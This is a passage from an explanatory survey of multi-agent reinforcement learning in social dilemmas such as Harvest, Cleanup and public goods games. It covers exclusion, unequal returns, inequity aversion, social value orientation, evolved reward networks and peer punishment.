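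Firing the beam was itself a social dilemma. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare policies from late in training that use the beam with those that don't. Whatever the others did, an agent earned more by firing, so the only equilibrium had all twelve firing. But the average return was highest when five agents fired and seven didn't. (A reviewer of the paper thought the plot put the peak at six.) Once more than five agents held their fire, each additional one raised the returns of those still firing and lowered the returns of the others that weren't.

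*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reproduced the collapse but not the recovery. Independent learners' returns in Harvest rose quickly to a peak, then fell and settled at a much lower level, with hardly any apples left on the map at the end of an episode. Equality was still high under every method compared. When every agent can reach the whole commons, they may all end up with similarly low returns.

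### Territory and the first agent to learn

To study exclusion, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, all of which ran the same learning algorithm. This agent took over a small part of the map, used the beam to keep the others out, and earned more than they did. It generally kept the apples in its territory growing, because an apple it left unpicked would still be there for it later, just as it was for the single agent on the small map. The other eleven exhausted most of the remaining map. Perolat and colleagues note that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and among people playing a similar game in the laboratory.

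In that experiment, only one agent had a beam weapon. The researchers then gave every agent the beam and used walls to divide the orchard into regions.

| Map | How easily an agent can keep others out | Did the early leader stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | easily | for a time |
| The same, with denser apples in one region | easily | yes |
| Walled regions with two more entrances each | with difficulty | no lasting lead |
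| No interior walls | with most difficulty | no lasting lead |

Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could more easily exclude others. An agent can hold a region with one entrance by guarding only that entrance, and on such maps the first agent to learn to do so could take most of the rewards for a long time.

The last column comes from a separate analysis of the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes, with its rewards tracked through the rest of training. Its lead eventually disappeared on the evenly stocked map with single entrances, but the other agents never caught up on the map with one richer region. An agent chosen for its early success has probably been lucky as well as skilled, so chance may explain some of the decline on the even map, but it would not produce the lasting lead on the other map.

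How to respond to one agent's lead depends on whether the lead is temporary or lasting. A head start in learning disappears if the other agents have time to learn the same skill. But if one agent holds the best land, the others may still earn less even after they become equally good at defending a region.

Exclusion also affects who benefits from improving the land. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) built a world where the most rewarding plant loses out to a weed unless agents tend it, and where no agent can reserve the crop for itself. Small groups of independent learners discovered weeding and watering, and largely stopped roaming, if wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high. In larger populations, cheaters exploited the crop and undermined the agents that grew it. Farming became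 stable again when the researchers added a way to pass it on across generations, so exclusion isn't the only way to protect the work of farming.

### Those who do the work earn less

Returns can also diverge when no agent excludes another. In Cleanup, only apples bring reward, so if some agents always clean and others always eat, the eaters earn much more than the cleaners.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove an exact version of this for a collective-risk game, which they use to test language models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool. If the pool misses its target, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. For two players i and j who contribute x_i and x_j, the expected payoffs u differ by

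$$u_i - u_j = c\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where c is 1 if the group reaches the target and 1 − p if it misses. Both players face the same pool and the same lottery, so only their own contributions separate them. If one gives 10, the other gives 30 and the group succeeds, they keep 30 and 10. A missed target narrows the gap without reversing it.

Independent learners in Cleanup can divide the work very unequally. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) describes a run in which five of six agents relied on a single cleaner, which could not keep the river clean, so few apples grew. When the six agents formed two teams of three or three teams of two, with rewards shared inside each team, they tended to settle on four pickers and two cleaners and earned the most. Specialisation makes returns unequal when each agent keeps what it picks, but a cleaner that shares its teammates' apples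 doesn't earn less than they do.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) measured how five agents divided the work in Cleanup. In the most productive group, agents valued the average return of the others as well as their own. The group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing throughout training. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost none of the river. Ranking agents by their final returns exaggerates small differences, but it can't explain a gap this large.

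The split is consistent with these agents' benevolence. An agent that values the others' average return gains equally from an apple whichever of them eats it, so its reward does not favour an even division. Fixed roles also save the walk between the river and the orchard.

To make such splits visible, Mohamed and colleagues report Nash welfare, which is essentially a geometric mean of the returns:

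$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^N (1+R^i)\right]^{1/N} - 1$$

Here R^i is agent i's return averaged over many episodes, so agents that take turns cleaning count as earning the same. Nash welfare equals the average return when all agents earn the same and drops sharply when one earns almost nothing. The most productive group had a Nash welfare of only 70, although its agents averaged about 300 apples each.

The same paper uses a smaller game, Escape Room, where the losing role is easier to see. With five agents, three have to pull a lever at the same time to open a door, and each loses 1 for pulling it. Every agent at the door then receives 10. The best total is 17, with two agents on 10 and three on −1. In every group that learned to open the door, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode unless the researchers added a record of past returns. Once some agents reliably pull the lever, the others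 do best by waiting at the door, so they have no incentive to take a turn at the lever.

Mohamed and colleagues also found inequality that came only from differences in how much agents valued apples. In Cleanup, they made each apple worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents. Those two ate about as many apples as the others but ended with about twice the return.

Specialisation and free riding can look alike because fewer agents clean in both cases. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tell them apart by the total waste the team clears. If the total doesn't fall as the number of cleaners drops, the team is probably specialising. If the total and the returns both fall, the other agents are probably free riding. Guo and colleagues found both patterns in teams of language models. The test doesn't show whether the cleaners share in the returns, so a productive team can pass it while its cleaners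 earn nothing.

### Starting unequal

So far the agents have started with equal wealth. In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) studied a population of 200 independent learners in which the richest 20% start with half the wealth. Random groups of six play a collective-risk game, in which each agent contributes either 10% of its wealth or nothing. The target is 0.3 times the population's average wealth. If a group misses it, there is a 0.3 probability that every member loses 70% of its remaining wealth.

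| | Rich agents | Poor agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 160 |
| Wealth of each | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Size of one contribution | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Contribution as a share of the target | 83% | 21% |
| How often they learned to contribute | 60–80% | 40–50% |

The last row covers all the risk levels at which the game is a dilemma. Each agent learns by keeping a score for each of its two moves. After each move, it adds the payoff to that move's score and lets both scores decay slightly. Payoffs are changes in the logarithm of wealth, so a 70% loss gives rich and poor agents the same payoff.

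Contributing changes an agent's payoff by log 0.9, or about −0.105, whether or not the group succeeds. Missing the target changes it on average by 0.3 × log 0.3, or about −0.361. An agent therefore gains by contributing only if this raises the group's chance of success by more than 0.105/0.361, or about 29 percentage points.

A poor agent rarely has that much influence. In a group of six poor agents, five must contribute to reach the target. The poor contributed 41% of the time at this level of risk, and at that rate one agent's contribution raises the chance of success from about 1% to about 9%. A rich agent grouped with five poor ones raises the chance from about 1% to about 93%, because the group then needs only one other contributor.

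About a quarter of the groups had no rich member, and 95.5% of those groups missed the target. Merhej and colleagues also compared populations with the same willingness to contribute. If every agent contributes 62% of the time, a population with equal wealth reaches the target in 85% of games and the unequal one in 63%. The unequal population fails more often because some groups have more wealth than they need while others can barely reach the target.

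Their follow-up study, *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022), confirmed that unequal populations contributed about as much in total as equal ones but failed up to twice as often. Rich agents contributed a larger share of their wealth than poor agents did, yet still ended with a larger share of the total, especially when the risk of disaster was high. Within a group, contributors end up behind non-contributors of the same wealth. But a rich agent's group always includes at least one rich agent, itself, so it suffers fewer disasters, and this outweighed what it contributed.

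Larger groups mixed rich and poor agents more thoroughly and narrowed the difference in success between them. In equal populations, the success rate fell from 85% in pairs to about 40% in groups of twenty, because more agents had to coordinate. In unequal populations it stayed near 50%, so they outperformed equal populations in the largest groups.

These patterns depend on how agents learn. Merhej and colleagues cite evolutionary models in which inequality helps cooperation if rich and poor copy one another. They also cite an experiment with people in which the rich contributed too little and the poor too much. The simulations show what independent trial and error can produce, but they are not a reliable guide to how rich people behave.

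### Is a commons saved by exclusion a success?

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who rebuilt the 2017 commons game in an AI Safety Camp project, object to treating its recovery as a solution. They argue that if agents relieve scarcity by removing competitors or privatising the resource, the lesson for real shortages is alarming. They concede that Perolat and colleagues set out to describe what learning agents do, not to prescribe it.

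That aim answers much of the objection. Perolat and colleagues put "solved" in quotation marks when they apply it to the tragedy of the commons, and they report falling peace and rising inequality alongside the gains. They still suggest that trial and error may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use. Their results limit this claim even if only the total number of apples matters. The equilibrium in which everyone fires yields fewer apples than a mixture of armed and peaceful agents, and the lone armed agent saved its own territory while the rest of the orchard collapsed.

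The ecological benefit may also depend on the set-up. Perolat and colleagues found in 2017 that tagging raised sustainability, but in the ten-agent version by Dougherty and colleagues, it was associated with higher rewards and lower sustainability. The latter was a small, student-style project with three experimental conditions, so the difference may come from the implementation. The 2017 evidence also has gaps, and one reviewer asked how many runs the plot of the three phases was based on.

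Agents can learn restraint without exclusion, but in experiments by Mohamed and colleagues they had to value one another's rewards to do so. Seven agents in Harvest that valued estimates of one another's rewards earned twice the collective return of ordinary independent learners and ate their apples, on average, four times later in the episode. Agents with access to one another's true rewards collected even more, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent, and the group's Nash welfare fell below that of the ordinary learners.

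## Agents that dislike unequal rewards

A group of agents that value one another's rewards can be productive even though one member receives almost all of the reward. A designer who also wants an even division can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever its earnings differ from those of others.

The idea comes from behavioural economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt tried to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when two of them bargain face to face. People also free ride when contributions are voluntary, but keep cooperating when they can punish free riders at a cost to themselves. Fehr and Schmidt showed that all of this behaviour fits a population in which some people care about equity and the rest are selfish. The economic environment determines which type dominates.

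### What it costs to be ahead or behind

Let r_1 to r_N be the payoffs of N players. In this model, player i's utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha B_i - \beta A_i, \qquad B_i = \sum_{j:\,r_j > r_i}\frac{r_j - r_i}{N-1}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{j:\,r_j < r_i}\frac{r_i - r_j}{N-1}$$

B_i is the average lead that the other players have over player i, counting zero for anyone who is not ahead, and α sets how heavily that lead is penalized. A_i is player i's own average lead over the others, counting zero for anyone who is not behind, and β sets the weight of that penalty. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, the 2018 paper that brought the model to learning agents, treats the two penalties as very simple models of envy and guilt, though here those names refer only to terms in a formula.

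In a group of five agents with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, one agent has a reward of 10 and the other four have 4 each. The agent with 10 is 6 ahead of each of the others, so it loses 0.05 × (4 × 6)/4 = 0.3 and has a utility of 9.7. Each of the others is 6 behind one agent and level with three, so it loses 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 and has a utility of −3.5. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α exceeds β for most people, though the evidence on this is mixed.

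In the five-player public goods game, an agent earns 0.4 more by keeping its stake than by contributing it. If the other four all contribute, a free rider finishes 1 ahead of each of them and incurs a guilt penalty of β, so contributing is better only if β is above 0.4. If x of the other four contribute, the penalty is βx/4. With β = 0.6, the penalty exceeds the 0.4 gain only if at least three others contribute.

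Envy on its own discourages contributing. At α = 5, a contributor loses 1.25 to envy if one other player keeps its stake, and it could avoid that loss by keeping its own stake too. Envy helps the group only if players have another way to equalize rewards, such as a fine.

### Running totals for longer games

The formula needs one payoff per player, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest eat apples at different moments. If they compared rewards step by step, an agent would count as ahead of everyone for the single step on which it ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

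$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second number that sets how fast old rewards fade. On each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two penalties, which are computed from the totals e instead of the payoffs r. Every agent can see everyone's total. (The paper misprints a subscript in the guilt term; *Fairness over Equality* prints it correctly.) The penalties change only the reward the agents learn from, and the researchers still score the group by its apples and fines.

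β = 0.05 has a stronger effect than its size suggests, because an agent incurs the penalty on every step while it is ahead. Suppose the total keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next, as in the follow-up *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). Half of an apple's effect on the total then remains after about 27 steps, and its effects over all steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. If an agent eats one apple while ahead of k of the four others and stays ahead of them, the added guilt penalty is 0.05 × 40 × k/4 = k/2 before discounting. The apple is worth 1, so eating it is a net loss for an agent that leads all four others, while an agent that leads only one keeps half of the apple's value.

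Envy builds up in the same way. If one rival eats an apple and stays ahead, an envious agent loses 5 × 40/4 = 50 in total. A fine takes 1 from the shooter and 50 from the rival, which erases any ordinary lead. It also leaves the shooter 1 further behind the other three agents. With these numbers, the shooter gains more than it loses from a hit once the rival is more than about three apples ahead.

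### Guilt, envy and delayed harm

The two penalties lead to cooperation in different ways. Guilt lowers the reward an agent gets from defecting. Envy gives agents that earn less a reason to fine those that earn more, and the fines make defection less profitable.

Guilt and envy also help with the delay that makes these games hard to learn. A dirty river or a stripped patch does its harm late, but the free rider pulls ahead at once. Guilt penalises the free rider while it is still overeating, and envy leads others to fine it at about the same time, so the learner can connect the penalty with the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. Delayed guilt lost its benefit in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest.

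Three small games served as a further check on the penalties. In each, two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Ordinary learners had no reason to press it and did not. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent apples to the other room, even when the apples came out of their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples, although they gained none themselves.

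In the larger games, the researchers tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | two of five agents clean steadily; large collective return | small improvement |
| Envy | no improvement | much larger improvement, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead fastest by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others to eat. Mohamed and colleagues report that aversion to being ahead makes agents share such work. A fine has no comparable effect, because it makes staying in the orchard less rewarding but doesn't make it clearer that cleaning would help.

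In Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples alone, and guilt is a poor signal of when to do so. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the rapidly changing layout of the apples, which makes guilt noisy. A simpler reason may also be that agents stripping the orchard at the same pace earn similar rewards, so they feel little guilt however much damage they do. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports an equality score of 0.99 for ordinary learners that stripped a two-agent Harvest.

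A single envious agent could keep the other four from overharvesting, but its fines wasted more reward than other forms of punishment do. Each fine cancels the reward from 51 apples. The fines cancelled much of the gain, so the group ate far more apples than its collective return suggests.

Guilt avoids those losses, but it works only when most of the group has it. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" because a selfish agent can stay in the orchard while the guilty ones clean. They add that their agents react to outcomes instead of predictions, which causes problems in games with a lot of chance. The experimenter also has to choose the mix of preferences in a group, and they expected this choice to matter most where agents' outcomes are asymmetric.

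### A target for the agent's share

Inequity aversion always pulls an agent towards equality. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent have its own preferred division. They borrowed a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which expresses the division between oneself and others as an angle:

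$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\right|$$

Here r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other agents, θ^SVO is the agent's target angle, and w sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target. As before, the agents compare smoothed rewards. At a reward angle of 0° the agent gets all the reward, at 45° it earns as much as the average of the others, and at 90° the others get all the reward.

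In the earlier example, the agent with 10 among four with 4 is at about 22°. For each of the four, the others average 5.5, which puts it at about 54°. With a target of 45°, the rich agent misses by 23° and each poor agent by 9°, so the rich agent receives the larger penalty. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the poor agents' penalties were far larger than the rich agent's. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so 100 against 40 gives the same penalty as 10 against 4.

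An agent with a target of 0° is more hostile than the label "individualistic" suggests, because the formula penalises it whenever the others earn anything. An ordinary independent learner would be indifferent to the others' rewards.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches, each of which dies when an agent eats its last apple. They gave every agent in a uniform population the same target, and drew the targets in mixed populations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average collective return, followed by equality.

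| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588; 0.90 | −10; 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666; 0.97 | 1; 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553; 0.29 | 564; 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764; 0.95 | 6; 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861; 0.91 | 319; 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168; 0.76 | 1,939; 0.87 |

(Equality means little in the Cleanup populations with returns near zero.)

Pure altruists produced a high collective return but divided it very unevenly. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. Most agents specialised in serving the group, while a few collected nearly all of the reward despite that preference. Collective return alone would not have shown this inequality. The median agent earned about 1.8 times as much in mixed populations as in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and about 3.4 times as much in Cleanup.

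The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, which McKee and colleagues credit for the difference. No uniform population had a target of 60° or 75°, so the high return in Cleanup may come from agents being strongly but not completely altruistic. At 45°, where the table has both types of population, the mixed one did only slightly better. Among the mixed populations with a high average target, a wider spread of targets raised the median return a little in HarvestPatch and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

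The evidence that the targets changed behaviour is stronger. The researchers took one successful mixed population per game and recorded 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and more often went to the river while they could still see apples in the orchard. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple of a patch and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch. These results come from only two populations, and the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

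In a follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that mixed targets produced varied policies across a range of dilemmas. Agents that learned a best response to these varied policies coped better with new partners in some situations.

### Evolving the preference

Hughes and colleagues found their penalties by trying many values of α and β. In 2019, Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search instead. Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a reward network, with two hidden units, that turned all five players' running totals into an extra reward. The policy network learned from the game's reward plus the extra one. On a slower timescale, the algorithm copied and mutated the more successful networks in a population of 50.

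What the algorithm counted as success made the difference. Without reward networks, groups earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The researchers then compared three arrangements:

- Each agent had its own reward network, and the groups were random. Returns in Cleanup stayed near zero, and those in Harvest rose only moderately.
- Each agent had its own reward network, and the experimenters grouped cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. Returns were very high in both games. The same grouping without reward networks did nothing.
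- All five agents in an episode used one reward network, and the algorithm selected reward networks by the group's total return. Returns were about as high as with the matched groups or the hand-designed penalties of 2018, even though the groups were random.

The first result agrees with evolutionary theory. When a reward network makes an agent clean the river, the cleaning also provides apples for the four other agents, who collect more of them and leave more copies of their own networks. Matching cooperators with one another removes this disadvantage but requires a reliable record of who cooperated. If the agents share a reward network, no record is needed, because the network is judged by the group's return. Selection then favors reward networks that benefit the group, while the policy networks still compete on individual returns.

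Different preferences evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, a simple network that treated other agents' rewards as rewarding was enough. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a way to keep other agents from overharvesting. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. A preference tuned in one game may therefore not suit another.

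The reward network did worse and was less stable when it used the rewards agents expected to receive instead of the ones they had just received. This version probably helped little until the agents had learned to predict their rewards well. Both versions gave the agents perfect knowledge of one another's actual or expected rewards.

### When agents are unequal to begin with

Inequity-averse agents treat a difference in rewards as a sign that somebody has defected. This is reasonable when agents are identical, but when they differ, some can earn less even if everyone behaves the same way. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir et al., 2026) shows how the comparison can reward defection in such cases.

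The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two suspects, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The last two columns show each suspect's payoffs rescaled so that the suspect's worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

| First suspect, second suspect | Payoffs | Gap | Rescaled payoffs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
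| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |

The second suspect is worse off than the first in every row. When both are cooperating, it can save itself one year by switching to defection, which also narrows the gap from 5 to 2. With α = 5, its utility rises from −6 − 25 = −31 to −5 − 10 = −15, so envy increases its gain from defecting from 1 to 16. Guilt lowers the first suspect's utility, even though it did nothing to create its lead.

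Rescaling makes the gap zero when both cooperate, so envy no longer creates a false incentive to defect. The second suspect now feels guilt if it defects against a cooperator, because it moves ahead on the rescaled measure. But its extra year of freedom is still worth 1, so guilt prevents defection only if β is above 1, and otherwise the original dilemma remains.

In longer games nobody knows the best and worst outcomes in advance. Demir and colleagues therefore take the lowest and highest running totals that each agent has reached so far, L_i and H_i, and rescale its current total to

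$$\frac{e_i^t - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

They also add a multiplier for each agent, which strengthens the penalties for agents with more influence over the environment. Each agent now reads the totals of the agents it can see, and for the rest it copies the most recent estimate held by a visible neighbour. Local communication therefore replaces the automatic sharing of everyone's totals, but agents still have to report their earnings honestly.

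The experiments used ordinary deep Q-learners in the Coin Game and a ten-agent Harvest. In one version of Harvest, five agents got a reward of 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. Under standard inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With a social value orientation of 45°, the low-reward agents kept moving but aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, since removing a richer agent narrowed the gap. With the three changes, both types stayed in play about equally, and returns and sustainability improved.

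The other tests gave similar results. In a Coin Game with unequal rewards, selfish learners took every coin and averaged about zero, while standard inequity aversion brought partial cooperation. With the modified version, both agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and they learned this sooner. In a Harvest game where five agents had a wider beam, standard inequity aversion raised returns over those of selfish learners but widened the gap between the agents with the wider beam and the others, while the modified version closed that gap.

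Demir and colleagues report these gains as learning curves averaged over ten runs, with no table of their size. They compare the original methods with all three changes at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributes. They also set the multipliers by hand, and the right values are not obvious. In one Coin Game, after a particular agent takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. The selfish version of that agent still earned less, because its rival collected most of those coins. The agent with this ability was given a multiplier for inequity aversion of 8, against 13.5 for the standard agent.

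Rescaling also changes what counts as fair. An agent that never earns more than a little can still be near the top of its own range, and its low returns then don't count as unfair under the modified penalties. Demir and colleagues intend this, because they want each agent to do well by its own standard. Narrowing the difference in actual returns would require another method, such as making fairness an objective for the whole group.

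### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism gets work done but can leave the proceeds with a few agents, and a dislike of inequality does little against a commons that everyone depletes equally. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei and colleagues put both motives into one utility function. They posted the paper in July 2026, but it carries the heading of a 2022 conference, so the experiments are probably several years old. For two agents, the utility is

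$$u = \left(\alpha\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, not the envy parameter used above. At ρ = 1 the utility is a plain weighted average, which amounts to mixing the agents' rewards directly. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more, and for very negative ρ the utility approaches the smaller of the two. (The paper gives ρ = 0 as the value that ignores inequality, but according to the formula it is ρ = 1.) With α = 0.3, three ways to divide 14 apples have these utilities:

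| Own return, other's return | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 10 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup. An agent with these settings still prefers to give most of the apples away, though less strongly than at ρ = 1. It would like an equal division best only if ρ were much lower. The function uses the rewards that both agents later collected in the recorded episode, so it accounts for future rewards without having to predict them. The less successful version by Wang and colleagues relied on predictions.

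In the main test, two agents played a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for ordinary learners. Together they earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for ordinary pairs. Pairs that learned from the average of both agents' rewards earned 0.18. They cleaned almost as much in total, but one agent did all the cleaning. The advantage over inequity-averse agents was smaller when the beam was reliable, with both agents cleaning in six of ten runs compared with three.

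In Cleanup, reducing the weight on the agent's own return while holding ρ fixed increased the total amount of cleaning. At the lowest weights, however, returns and work became much less equal, much as they did among the pure altruists of McKee and colleagues. Lowering ρ alone made returns and work more equal and hardly changed the total amount of cleaning.

In Harvest, most of the improvement came from altruism, because returns were already close to equal and a preference for fairness had little inequality to reduce. Agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, against 0.43 to 0.58 for the other methods, but this comparison used a single random seed. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 only partly prevented the collapse.

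Nearly all of these results come from pairs, where an agent can easily tell whose behaviour affected its partner's return. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewards unrelated to an agent's own actions add noise and slow its learning, and larger groups would probably make this worse. Their agents also tended not to punish free riders. In a group where all agents have the same preferences, this avoids losing reward to fines, but it would leave them with little defence against a selfish newcomer.

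## Punishing free riders

A selfish newcomer in a group of cooperators has no reason to contribute unless free riding lowers its return. In many of these games, the other agents can sanction it with either a time-out, which removes it from play for a while, or a fine, which subtracts points from its return.

A fine takes the same amount of reward from its target in any situation, whereas a time-out takes only what the target would have earned in the meantime. An agent that eats an apple every five steps loses five apples during a 25-step time-out, but an agent in a stripped orchard loses nothing. Time-outs therefore deter least when the commons has already collapsed. However, a fined agent keeps eating until it learns to stop, while an agent in time-out eats nothing, so time-outs can protect a resource even if no agent learns restraint, as tagging did in the 2017 commons game.

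Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used both lost points and time out of play as punishments in the same games. A first hit with an agent's beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If the target is hit again while the mark lasts, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

In peer punishment, agents sanction one another without a central authority. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner in an interaction, from third-party punishment, in which a bystander punishes one of the participants. In the public goods game, all five players share the pot, so every fine is direct punishment.

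### How large a fine has to be

Without fines, an agent in the five-player public goods game loses 0.4 for each unit it contributes. Suppose each of the other four players fines it by d whenever it keeps its stake. Agent i keeps its stake with probability 1 − p_i, so its expected payoff and the slope become

$$V_i = \tfrac{3}{5}\sum_j p_j - p_i - 4d\,(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial p_i} = -0.4 + 4d$$

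Contributing raises a learner's own return once d exceeds 0.1. As before, the slope does not depend on how much the others contribute. If the fines are certain and large enough, a learner that follows this slope moves towards contributing from any starting point. This holds even in a group of free riders, as long as they fine the learner.

With k players and a multiplier of r, the condition is d > (1 − r/k)/(k − 1). For 30 players and a multiplier of 3, each fine only has to exceed about 0.03. The total fine has to exceed 0.9, compared with 0.4 in the small group, but it is split among 29 agents. Fines this small are enough only if all 29 agents notice the free rider and punish it.

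Agents also make mistakes. If each of the four fines a free rider with probability q and a contributor with probability u, the slope is

$$-0.4 + 4d\,(q-u)$$

The rates q and u affect the slope only through their difference. At d = 0.2, the others have to fine free riders at least 50 percentage points more often than contributors. If they fine everyone equally often, the slope stays at −0.4, however large the fines are.

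### Who pays for punishing

Punishing usually costs the punisher something, if only the time it takes to aim. Let each fine cost c, and let agent i fine each free rider with probability q_i. Its expected cost is c·q_i times the expected number of free riders among the others, so the slope of its payoff in q_i is

$$-c\sum_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

Punishing free riders lowers an agent's expected return in the current round as long as any other agent sometimes keeps its stake. A learner that considers only the current round therefore learns to stop punishing. Leaving punishment to others is second-order free riding, and an agent can do it while contributing to the pot in every round.

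Suppose c and d are both 0.15 and one agent keeps its stake. If the other four all fine it, it loses 0.6, more than the 0.4 it gained. If it contributes from then on, the others each earn 0.6 more per round, well above the 0.15 each gave up once to impose the fine. But an agent that imposed no fine gets the same 0.6. Three fines total 0.45, which is still more than 0.4, so one punisher can drop out without changing the result. If a second drops out, the remaining fines total 0.3 and free riding is profitable again.

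One proposed remedy is a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish those who fail to punish. Somebody then has to punish the agents that ignore the metanorm, and so on without end. To limit this regress, Dasgupta and Musolesi describe having all players pay into a fund for fines before the game starts, which reveals who has not paid even if nobody defects later. A third remedy is to reward agents for punishing, either directly or through a better reputation.

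Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether reputation is enough. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds per episode and 2,000 episodes. Each agent had separate deep Q-networks for playing and punishing, plus a third for choosing a partner in the populations that allowed this. Cooperating raised an agent's public reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. The researchers tried two payoff schemes for punishing:

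| | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, scheme 1 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, scheme 2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Punishing a cooperator, either scheme | −10 | −3 | −13 |

Under the first scheme, no population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even when agents could choose their partners by reputation. Under the second, all populations came to cooperate. An agent benefits from a better reputation only when agents next choose partners, and that benefit may have come too late or been too small to offset an immediate loss of 3. Reputation might still make punishing worthwhile if the loss were smaller, but the researchers did not test this.

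All their other results use the second scheme, in which punishing a defector is profitable in itself. They compared direct punishment, third-party punishment and the two combined, each with and without partner selection, over 20 repeats.

- **Direct punishment** went badly at first. Agents often punished cooperators, and defection was widespread. From about episode 140 they learned to aim their punishments at defectors. Cooperation rose rapidly only later, around episode 350, and punishment then became rare. The populations settled at slightly less cooperation than the others but earned the most.
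- **Third-party punishment** hit defectors more accurately from the start, and cooperation rose sooner. The agents never completely stopped punishing cooperators, perhaps because defectors became rare before every agent had learned whom to punish.
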